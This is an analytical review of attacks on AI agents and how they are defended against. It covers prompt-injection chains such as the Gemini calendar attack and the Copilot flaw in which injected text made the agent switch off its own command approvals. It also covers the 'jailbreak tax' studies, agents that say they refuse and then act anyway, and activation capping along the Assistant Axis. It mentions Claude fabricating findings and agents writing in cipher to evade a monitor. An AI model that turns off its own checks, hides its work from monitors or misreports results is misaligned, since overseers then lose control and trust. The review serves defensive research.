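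Gemini is meant to delete meetings, open links and switch on lights when asked, so its developers had no reason to train it to refuse these requests. The clearest exception is the abusive speech, in which Google Assistant read out a message wishing the user dead. A model would probably decline to write such a message if asked directly. The data thefts are harder to classify. A careful assistant should not send a user's meetings to a stranger's website, but the instructions presented this as simply opening a link.

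Several of the invitation titles did give Gemini a new job, such as opening links, and some added that this was not a role-play. In an appendix, Brodt and colleagues treat the new job as the privilege escalation and call it social engineering. In their table, they instead list the delayed trigger as the privilege escalation, but in the main text they describe that trigger as a way to evade defences during initial access. Nassi and colleagues report no trial without the new job, so, as with Morris II, we can't tell whether it contributed anything.

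The attack did escalate privileges in another sense. Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker started with the calendar agent and gained the powers of the smart-home agent, or of any app that Gemini could open on the phone. A calendar title should not be able to affect the heating. This is close to the ordinary meaning of privilege escalation, because the attacker could reach more tools, whether or not the model became more willing to do anything. Brodt and colleagues count the step from Gemini to Zoom as lateral movement.

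### The escalation column in the survey of 36 incidents

The calendar attack is fairly typical of the cases in the survey. The table below groups the entries that Brodt and colleagues list under privilege escalation.

| Method listed | 2023–2024 | 2025–January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Instruction override | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Control bypass | 1 | 11 | 12 |
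| Other | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All incidents | 15 | 21 | 36 |

The two role-play cases are Morris II and the attack on the shopping assistant. Ben Nassi co-wrote both studies and the survey.

An instruction override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and follow new ones. This changes whose instructions the model follows, and may or may not require overcoming a refusal. In an October 2024 attack, for example, a web page got ChatGPT to save a false memory, which then made it fetch new instructions from the attacker's GitHub page. ChatGPT normally saves memories and opens web pages, so the page's text had to displace the user's request but probably didn't have to overcome any training against those actions.

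Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection as attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Under this definition, the ten override entries describe the injection itself, so the survey counts one event as two stages.

The "other" group is mixed. It includes Freysa's "tool confusion" and one clear jailbreak, in which the attacker disguised forbidden requests as ASCII art to get harmful answers. The entries for attacks on two office assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise, refer to automatic retrieval. They seem to describe how the attacker's email or document ended up alongside private data in the model's input, which is a feature of the application.

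Only three of the 36 entries, then, plainly name a jailbreak in the usual sense of getting past a trained refusal. Others may have involved one, since the labels are too short to cover everything a prompt did. Brodt and colleagues can also defend the column by their own definition, because in one passage they extend jailbreaking to bypassing any "safety or capability boundary". Nearly any successful attack gets past some boundary, so this definition covers almost every entry, but it also makes the claim that jailbreaking is the usual second step much less informative.

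### A coding agent that switched off its own approvals

"Control bypass" is the largest group, and 11 of its 12 entries date from 2025 or later. Most of these attacks appear to have got around a check in the application. The best example is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025.

Copilot's agent can run commands on the programmer's computer, and a setting determines whether it must ask for approval first. The attacker put an instruction in material that the agent would read while working, such as a comment in source code. The instruction made the agent turn on what programmers call "YOLO mode", which let it run the attacker's commands without approval. Security researchers call this remote code execution, and it is one of the most serious outcomes of an attack because the attacker can install any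 software on the computer.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the text in the comment was a plain instruction that needed no persona or argument. One variant hid the instruction in invisible characters. Changing a setting is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the model had little reason to refuse.

Text in a model's input normally cannot change a limit like the approval check. The check failed because the agent could edit the setting it depended on. This is privilege escalation in the conventional sense, because the agent needed permission to run a command before the edit but not afterwards. A model trained to resist every known role-play jailbreak could still have made the edit, but the attack would have failed if the agent had been unable to change the setting.

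Brodt and colleagues also credit the Copilot attack with persistence, presumably because the changed setting stays in place for later sessions.

### More stages per attack, in a selected sample

The survey's main finding is that attacks have become longer. The three attacks from 2023 went through an average of 2.7 of the seven stages, compared with 3.75 for the twelve from 2024 and just under 4 for the 21 since then. Most of the increase therefore came in 2024, when researchers first demonstrated persistence and lateral movement. This is partly because the products changed, since attackers can plant instructions in an application's memory only if it has one.

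The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks reached at least four stages. It gives at least 15 in the introduction, at least 21 in the abstract and 22 in its table of stages, where 13 attacks have four stages and nine have five. These counts also depend on the doubtful escalation column. Without it, the 13 four-stage attacks would drop to three stages, and only the nine five-stage attacks, out of 36 in total, would still reach four.

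None of this shows how often such attacks happen in practice. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of which are demonstrations by researchers, and Rehberger alone accounts for 12 of the 36. Researchers have more reason to publish a long new chain of steps than another simple theft, so published attacks could get longer even if criminals' attacks did not.

### What PIAtlas adds

PIAtlas, the October 2026 survey by Damianakis and Psounis, helps to explain why the labels in the escalation column fit together so badly. Its six classes, all based on how the attacker constructs the text, often occur together:

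- **Instruction manipulation** changes the order itself, for example by cancelling earlier orders.
- **Structural spoofing** imitates a trusted source.
- **Obfuscation** disguises the words.
- **Social engineering** gives a reason to comply.
- **Scenario framing** changes the situation, and includes personas.
- **Output coercion** dictates the form of the answer.

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier schemes and found that most of them organise attacks by something other than how they are constructed, or mix several principles. They describe the kill chain as organised by stage, with delivery, goal and target mixed in. In its escalation column, for example, "role-play" describes how the attacker worded the text, "control bypass" describes what the text achieved, and "zero-click RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) describes how it arrived.

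They also applied their classes to 13 publicly disclosed incidents, including the Copilot flaw. All 13 involved instruction manipulation, but only two also involved scenario framing. In many of them, the attacker's main technique was the way they delivered the text, such as hiding it from human readers.

Larger collections show much the same pattern. Scenario framing appeared in 13.6 per cent of 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, but in only about 4 per cent of 4,000 templates from a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The contestants relied much more on imitating a trusted source (76 per cent), disguising their words (69 per cent) and social engineering (67 per cent). A language model assigned these labels, and one of the researchers checked 300 of them. The contest sample over-represents attempts that got the assistant to call its email function.

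These figures are consistent with the early collections of jailbreaks, in which nearly every prompt involved some form of pretending. Damianakis and Psounis left out collections of harmful requests that didn't involve overriding an application's instructions. Models usually refuse those requests, and a persona can weaken the refusal, but many injections don't trigger a refusal in the first place.

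The four agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) contain no scenario-framed templates, so a good score on them doesn't measure how well a defence handles role-play attacks.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Training and safety prompts are meant to make the model harder to fool. Four other safeguards limit what can happen if a persona or a plain instruction fools it anyway. Brodt and colleagues rate the cost of each by judgement rather than measurement.

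| Safeguard | Loss of usability | Effort to build | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Medium | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Sandboxing | High | High | Low |
| Fixed plans | Medium | Medium | Low |

**Least privilege** means the agent has only the tools it needs for the current step. Gemini does not need control of the windows to read out a calendar, and it needs no tools to respond to a thank-you. The builder has to redesign the agent so that code can grant and withdraw tools, then update the rules for every new tool. If the rules are too strict, they will block requests that combine several apps, which are a large part of an assistant's appeal.

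Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a useful guide to which permissions matter most for data theft. An application is at risk if it reads untrusted text, can access private data and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A builder might, for example, let the agent contact only a list of trusted sites, but someone has to keep the list current. In an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers showed that an attacker could spend five dollars on an expired domain that was still on the trusted list and receive customer data there.

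**User confirmation** was among Google's main fixes. The windows now open only if the user agrees, so a mistake by the model is no longer enough to open them. Confirming takes time and attention, and a user who has approved many harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but they leave it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

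A confirmation is also useless if it comes too late or if the agent can turn it off. Notion AI, an assistant for a note-taking service, saved its edits before the user approved them, which gave an attacker a way to get data out. Copilot's agent could turn off the confirmation.

**Sandboxing** is the only one of the four that Brodt and colleagues class as outright prevention. Running Copilot's agent in a closed-off environment could have kept the attacker's commands away from the rest of the programmer's computer, although not from the code and passwords inside the sandbox. It also inconveniences users the most, because an agent often needs things outside the sandbox to do its job. It is hardly an option for a home assistant, which has to control physical objects such as windows.

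**Fixed plans** require the model to decide on all its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text. Code then allows only those steps. A request to read the calendar would produce a plan with no smart-home command, so a malicious title could not add one. The title could still affect the details of a permitted step, such as the wording of a reply. The agent also cannot change its plan after reading, which makes it bad at requests like "do what my boss asks in her email", where the necessary steps depend on the email.

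The delayed trigger in the calendar attack gets around a simple version of this safeguard. When the user says thank you, the model makes a new plan, and the malicious title is already in the conversation. To prevent this, the builder would have to keep outside text away from the planning step in every later turn. Nassi and colleagues propose a related check, in which the application compares what it would do with and without the outside data and checks with the user when the two differ. This would require extra calls to the model.

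Fixed plans also depend on the user being honest. The shopping assistant followed a plan too, but the model made that plan from a request the attacker had written.

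## Whether a jailbroken model can still carry out the later steps (2024–2026)

A jailbreak is only useful in a longer attack if the model still works well afterwards. Freysa's agent had to make a single function call, which almost any model can do. GTG-1002 needed Claude to map networks, write exploits and sort stolen data, and Claude sometimes made up its findings. Models also make things up without a jailbreak, so the GTG-1002 case doesn't show whether the jailbreak made Claude any worse.

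Since 2024, researchers have measured how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. Early studies found that the damage was often severe. The most recent study found much less damage in the best models, at least when they only had to answer questions.

### Jailbreaks that produced useless answers

An earlier paper had reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many researchers had missed such failures because they counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

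StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden requests with a stricter way of scoring the answers. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score therefore requires a model that is willing and able to help. The team checked the method against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT scorer overrated them by only 0.01.

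Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and most scored poorly. The low scores are not very reassuring, because an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

To separate ability from willingness, the researchers gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that another developer had trained not to refuse. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. However, they measured refusals here by searching for refusal phrases, the method they had just found unreliable. A jailbreak that merely confuses a model will produce both fewer recognisable refusals and worse answers, which may explain part of the pattern.

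### The jailbreak tax

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this loss and defines it more exactly as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears under a jailbreak, counting only the questions the model does not refuse. If a model normally gets 90 per cent of a test right but only 45 per cent when jailbroken, the tax is 50 per cent.

Measuring how well a jailbroken model performs requires questions with known answers, and few people can say whether a set of bomb instructions is correct. The researchers therefore took harmless maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made models refuse them by adding a rule to the system prompt, by giving the models extra training, or by rewriting the maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

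The loss of accuracy from the eight jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer would be. On the rewritten maths problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26 per cent of its accuracy, although two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

PAIR caused the largest losses. In this attack, a second model keeps rewriting the request, sometimes as role-play or fiction, until the target complies. Souly and colleagues had ranked PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks. Both results can hold if the loss depends on the task. StrongREJECT contains requests that a moderately capable model can answer, and an answer can score well despite small errors. In a maths problem, one slip usually makes the result wrong.

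Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax was lower for larger models. It was about as high for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion. It also did not rise with the difficulty of the maths.

### Anthropic's study of 28 jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and two other Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion about more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. Of the 28, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play, prompt injection and machine-optimised text.

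The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could compare accuracy with and without a jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7 per cent. The table shows the average loss and the losses on the benchmarks that need the most and the least reasoning, all calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

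| Share of normal accuracy lost | GPQA Diamond (most reasoning) | WMDP Bio (mostly recall) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 2% | 8% |

Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 per cent on WMDP Bio. The researchers suggest that a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks, and they differ in other ways too.

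Even the 7.7 per cent comes mostly from one benchmark, a set of questions about planning DNA cloning experiments. Opus 4.6 scored 97.0 per cent there without a jailbreak and 73.2 per cent with one, a loss of about a quarter. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about 3.5 per cent on average.

Ciphers explain much of the difference in performance loss between the models. In the transcripts that the researchers checked, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that misreads the question will probably get it wrong. Role-play and prompt-injection jailbreaks leave the question readable, and in the researchers' examples of these, the loss dropped sharply from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10 per cent in the stronger models. An attacker who can get a refund with a role-play prompt therefore has little reason to worry that the jailbreak will make the model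 less capable.

This may also be why Zhu and colleagues saw the jailbreak tax shrink in better models when Nikolić and colleagues had not. A stronger model can recover a question from a cipher, but not a detail that a second model dropped or distorted while rewriting the request, as may happen with PAIR. The Anthropic study included no attack of that kind.

### Why a safety case should not count on the loss

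A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. It might include the claim that a jailbroken model is too impaired to do serious harm. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this claim, and their results support the advice. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still beat an unimpaired Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. Safety depends on how much ability remains, and a strong model that loses some accuracy can still be the best one an attacker can get.

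The average also matters less than the best available jailbreak, because an attacker can choose which one to use. With one of the 28 jailbreaks, the strongest configuration lost only about 2 per cent of its accuracy, and that jailbreak also got past Anthropic's classifiers nearly every time.

Most of the other jailbreaks do not defeat those classifiers, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a successful attack than of how likely one is. In it, one company tested only its own models and assumed that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

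### A five-step chain, as an illustration

A small loss per step can become a large one over a whole attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps, a fully capable model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and any failure ends the attack. The attack then succeeds 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If a jailbreak reduces the success rate of every step by the average loss that Zhu and colleagues measured, the results are as follows.

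| | Each step | All five steps | All five, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 90% | 59% | 95% |
| 7.7% loss | 83% | 40% | 86% |
| 33.1% loss | 60% | 8% | 42% |

Without retries, the weaker model is nearly useless to the attacker, but the stronger one is still dangerous. The last column assumes that the attacker notices each failure and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. GTG-1002's operators, who checked Claude's results, could notice failures and retry in roughly this way, but the sender of an email worm cannot.

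The calculation treats accuracy on exam questions as if it were success at a step of an attack, which is a big assumption. It also applies the loss five times, although some attacks need the jailbreak only once. If the 33.1 per cent loss applied to only one of the five steps, the chain would still succeed about 39 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on real sequences of steps, giving 30 open-ended biology tasks to a research agent that could call tools and delegate to other agents. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse. Nine jailbreaks reduced its average score by 40 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on the question benchmarks. The 40 per cent loss already covers whole tasks, so it should not be applied again at each step.

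Part of the 40 per cent loss came from making the agent hide its work. When the researchers first tried the ciphers, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitoring program could have caught it. They therefore told the agent to write in cipher throughout, which it did only some of the time. But the four jailbreaks without a cipher also reduced its performance by more than 10 per cent each. The researchers expect that a skilled attacker could adapt jailbreaks to agents better than they did, so such an attacker might lose less than 40 per cent.

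### Agents that keep their abilities

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test, found much smaller losses. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport by email. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a set order, and the tools are harmless imitations. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to help and then fails gets little credit. Harmless versions of the same tasks measure what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

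The researchers slightly adapted a simple jailbreak template designed for chatbots and found that the jailbroken agents still carried out coherent sequences of steps. Nikolić and colleagues point out that the researchers tested only this template. The researchers themselves describe their tasks as relatively easy. The result is consistent with the later finding that plain-language jailbreaks only slightly reduce capable models' performance.

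Many models carried out a large number of the tasks when simply asked, without the jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training for chat does not fully carry over to agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which reviews 274 papers.

### Requests refused in chat and carried out by an agent

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* by Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tests that suggestion. Their test suite, BrowserART, contains 100 harmful tasks for an agent that controls a web browser, each paired with a similar request for a chatbot. GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the harmful requests in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case.

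GPT-4o was the worst of the eight models. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67 per cent of the tasks as an agent, but the other six attempted between 10 and 25 per cent. The researchers counted attempts and did not check whether an attempt would have caused the intended harm.

Adding a fixed text, similar to DAN, that told the agent it was in a sandbox and could do anything raised GPT-4o's rate from 74 to 94 per cent but left Claude 3 Opus at 11 per cent. Rewriting the tasks by hand raised the rates to 98 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

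Kumar and colleagues tested possible causes of the gap between chat and browser. Putting a very long web page before the chat requests made little difference, except with Gemini 1.5. Giving the chat models tools also had little effect. They suspect the gap arises because safety training includes few examples of agents at work. Another possible reason appears in the logs. Some agents wrote that they could not help and then clicked the button anyway, or refused several times and went ahead at a later step. An agent prompted again after each refusal has several chances to comply, whereas a chatbot in this test had one.

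More recent experiments have found the same gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Between 11 per cent (Command-R-7B) and 54 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of the requests that a model refused in chat still led to an unsafe tool call. A model's general readiness to comply in chat cannot explain this result, because the comparison includes only requests that the model had refused.

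However, some of those chat refusals may have had nothing to do with harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals of AgentHarm requests by the reason given and found that some mentioned only missing tools. A model that declines to send a threatening email because it has no email function may well send the email once it has that function. Comparisons between chat and agents therefore probably overstate the change in willingness.

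The program around the model can also greatly change how often it refuses. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents never refused a harmful task when they had no separate safety reasoning and no explicit option to refuse. With both added, they refused over 90 per cent of the time. Even without refusals, GPT-4o's harm score was only 0.31, so an agent that never refuses can still fail at much of the work.

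*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared the safety and ability of models on their own with those of the same models inside programs built for scientific work. Against the PAIR attack, GPT-5.5 refused 80 per cent of harmful requests on its own but 6 and 8 per cent inside two chemistry programs, and the attack's success rate rose from 2 to 60 per cent in both. Accuracy on science questions rose in some combinations of model and program and fell in others. With one model, a program called DrugAgent lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points but raised the success rate of attacks by 70 points.

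## The Assistant Axis experiment on holding a model to its default persona (2026)

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a way to resist role-play jailbreaks by adjusting a model's internal activations while it writes. They reused the prompts from the persona modulation study and found that these prompts move a model measurably away from its usual assistant character. Holding the model near that character cut harmful answers by more than half, but the prompts were initially so effective that many still worked.

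### Activations and persona vectors

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B), and each layer adds its own results to it. These running lists are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the latest token to predict the next token.

Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in that space. An activation's projection on a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends that way. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

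In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this idea to find "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each vector is a difference of means, the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't. Developers can monitor a trait by measuring projections on its vector. They can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting the vector while the model writes, a technique called steering.

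Chen and colleagues looked for individual traits, while Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the assistant falls among all the characters a model can play.

### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help write a list of 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and oracle, and five system prompts for each. Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character should answer differently from an acerbic one.

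Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identified itself as an AI, or no role-play. The researchers dropped the answers with no role-play and averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. This gave them up to two role vectors per role, and between 377 and 463 in total for each model studied.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' ordinary answers, written without a role, lay almost at the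 professional end of this direction but much closer to the middle of the other leading directions.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary answers minus the average activation of the fully played roles. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and ordinary answers averaged (8, 3) while role-played answers averaged (2, 3). The difference would be (6, 0), so the axis would point only along the first dimension.

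The researchers computed the axis separately at every layer. At the middle layer, it had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the main direction from the component analysis. They recommend the difference of means for other models because the main direction may not always relate to the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the main direction did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others.

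Activations also represent more than character. In ordinary chat, the directions from the component analysis explained 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

Some of the axis seems to exist before a model has learned to be an assistant. The researchers steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been through pre-training towards the Assistant end. When asked to complete a sentence about their purpose, these models more often described supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious calling. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training refines a character the model could already play.

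### Steering against 1,100 persona jailbreaks

To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model even when the system prompt told it to be an economist. After some steering away from the Assistant end, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The jailbreak test used 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, sampled from Shah and colleagues' prompts. The models gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time when given the question alone, and between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when the persona was added. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers and agreed with a human rater on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200.

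These rates are well above those in Shah and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different models and scoring. The persona was in the system prompt, where an outside attacker could rarely put it.

Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models refused only slightly more often, and in most cases they answered a safer version of the question. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators where it had previously suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. Steering in the opposite direction produced only slightly more harmful answers, perhaps because the rate was already high.

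### Setting the role first and asking later

In many staged attacks, the attacker prepares the model in one exchange and exploits it in a later one. Lu and colleagues tested a simple version. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of the 275 roles, and the user asked one of ten harmless questions unrelated to the role. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The researchers tried every combination, about 1.2 million.

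The further a model had moved from the Assistant end in its first answer, the more often it gave a harmful second answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmfulness. Models that stayed near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Away from that end, harmfulness also depended heavily on the character. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although the two characters were about equally far from the Assistant.

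The activations can therefore contain a warning for defenders before anyone asks for something harmful. A filter that checks each message separately could miss such an attack if neither message looks suspicious by itself. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a model left the Assistant end would also flag the angel persona, and a correlation of 0.5 is too weak a basis for deciding which conversations to block.

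The system prompt presumably stayed in the model's input for the second turn of the two-turn test, so the test doesn't show that a role lasts once its instructions are gone. Other results suggest that a role can fade. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change in position from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

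In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. An attacker who needs a long series of technical steps may therefore have to prompt the model back into the role.

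### Persona drift without an attacker

Lu and colleagues showed that a model can also leave the Assistant end when nobody is trying to jailbreak it, which they call persona drift. Earlier researchers had used the term for a model that gradually loses a personality assigned by its system prompt, rather than its default one. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model talking to itself drifted significantly in this earlier sense within eight rounds.

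The researchers had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding help and mostly did so during writing help. They drifted much further when the user confided emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one of these conversations, Llama encouraged a simulated user who was hinting at suicide. Capping the activations, as described below, prevented this when the researchers replayed the same user messages.

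The stability in coding conversations may not extend to long sessions with a coding agent. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in such sessions, using both scored probe questions and an instruction to output one command with no introduction. The second measure tests instruction following, so a model could fail it without any change of character. *ContextEcho* also measured behaviour rather than activations, so its findings may well be compatible with that stability.

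### How activation capping works

Constant steering changes every activation, even when the model is behaving normally, and this can make its answers worse. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a set minimum. (Despite its name, the cap is a floor.) At each capped layer, the program running the model applies this formula to the activation of every token:

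h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the floor. Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, so the minimum of the difference and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v from h adds 3v, which raises the projection from 2 to 5. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the minimum would be 0, and h would not change.

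In the two-number illustration, v is (1, 0), so capping changes an activation of (2, 9) to (5, 9). This restores the component that the researchers associate with the assistant and leaves the rest unchanged, including most of the information about what the model is writing about.

To choose the floor, the researchers looked at the projections of 912,000 answers from the earlier role experiments, some in character and some not. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They also tried different groups of layers, because capping a single layer had too little effect. The best groups were layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama, both in the second half of the model. They report no capping results for Gemma.

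Lu and colleagues add that the average assistant answer lies near the 25th percentile. This is hard to reconcile with the assistant's position near the top of the axis, unless they counted the percentiles down from that end. It also suggests that capping intervenes somewhat more often than Anthropic describes. Anthropic says capping acts only when activations leave their normal range, but if the floor is near the assistant's average, many normal answers must fall a little below it and be adjusted slightly.

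### What a cut of 60 per cent leaves

With the best settings, capping reduced the harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. (Anthropic's summary of the same work gives roughly 50.) To see whether the models lost any ability, the researchers used four benchmarks:

- **IFEval**: 541 problems on following instructions
- **MMLU Pro**: 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- **GSM8k**: 1,000 maths problems
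- **EQ-Bench**: 171 problems on emotional intelligence

Performance did not fall overall, and some settings slightly improved some scores. This is a good result because a model could also resist jailbreaks by refusing every request. But the researchers chose the settings using these same tests. They then tried the chosen settings on a few long conversations, but do not describe testing them on new jailbreak prompts, so the settings may be less effective against prompts that were not used to choose them.

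The cut is relative, and the starting rates were very high. The table applies the cut to the lowest and highest rates in the jailbreak test. It is only an illustration, since those rates include Gemma. The last column assumes that an attacker makes five independent attempts, each equally likely to work.

| Harmful answers before capping | After a 50% cut | After a 60% cut | At least one success in five attempts, after a 60% cut |
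|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 32.7% | 26.1% | 78% |
| 88.5% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 89% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely to fail again. Even so, harmful answers to a quarter or a third of these prompts is still far above the rate of 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the questions were asked without a persona. A shop that relied on capping to enforce its refund limit would lose money to the first few customers who tried to get around it.

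Capping would help more when combined with other safeguards. If a program outside the model also closed an account after two or three failed jailbreak attempts, many attackers would lose their accounts before succeeding, because capping makes each attempt less likely to work.

### The axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) report the most thorough replication so far in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two of their own English runs. The axis is evidently easy to reproduce and does not depend on the full list of roles.

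They repeated the steering test with a different jailbreak, AIM, in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. They combined it with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1 per cent of the requests. Strong steering towards the Assistant end lowered this to 22.9 per cent, a 55 per cent reduction. This supports the basic finding, but the test used only one jailbreak and applied constant steering rather than capping.

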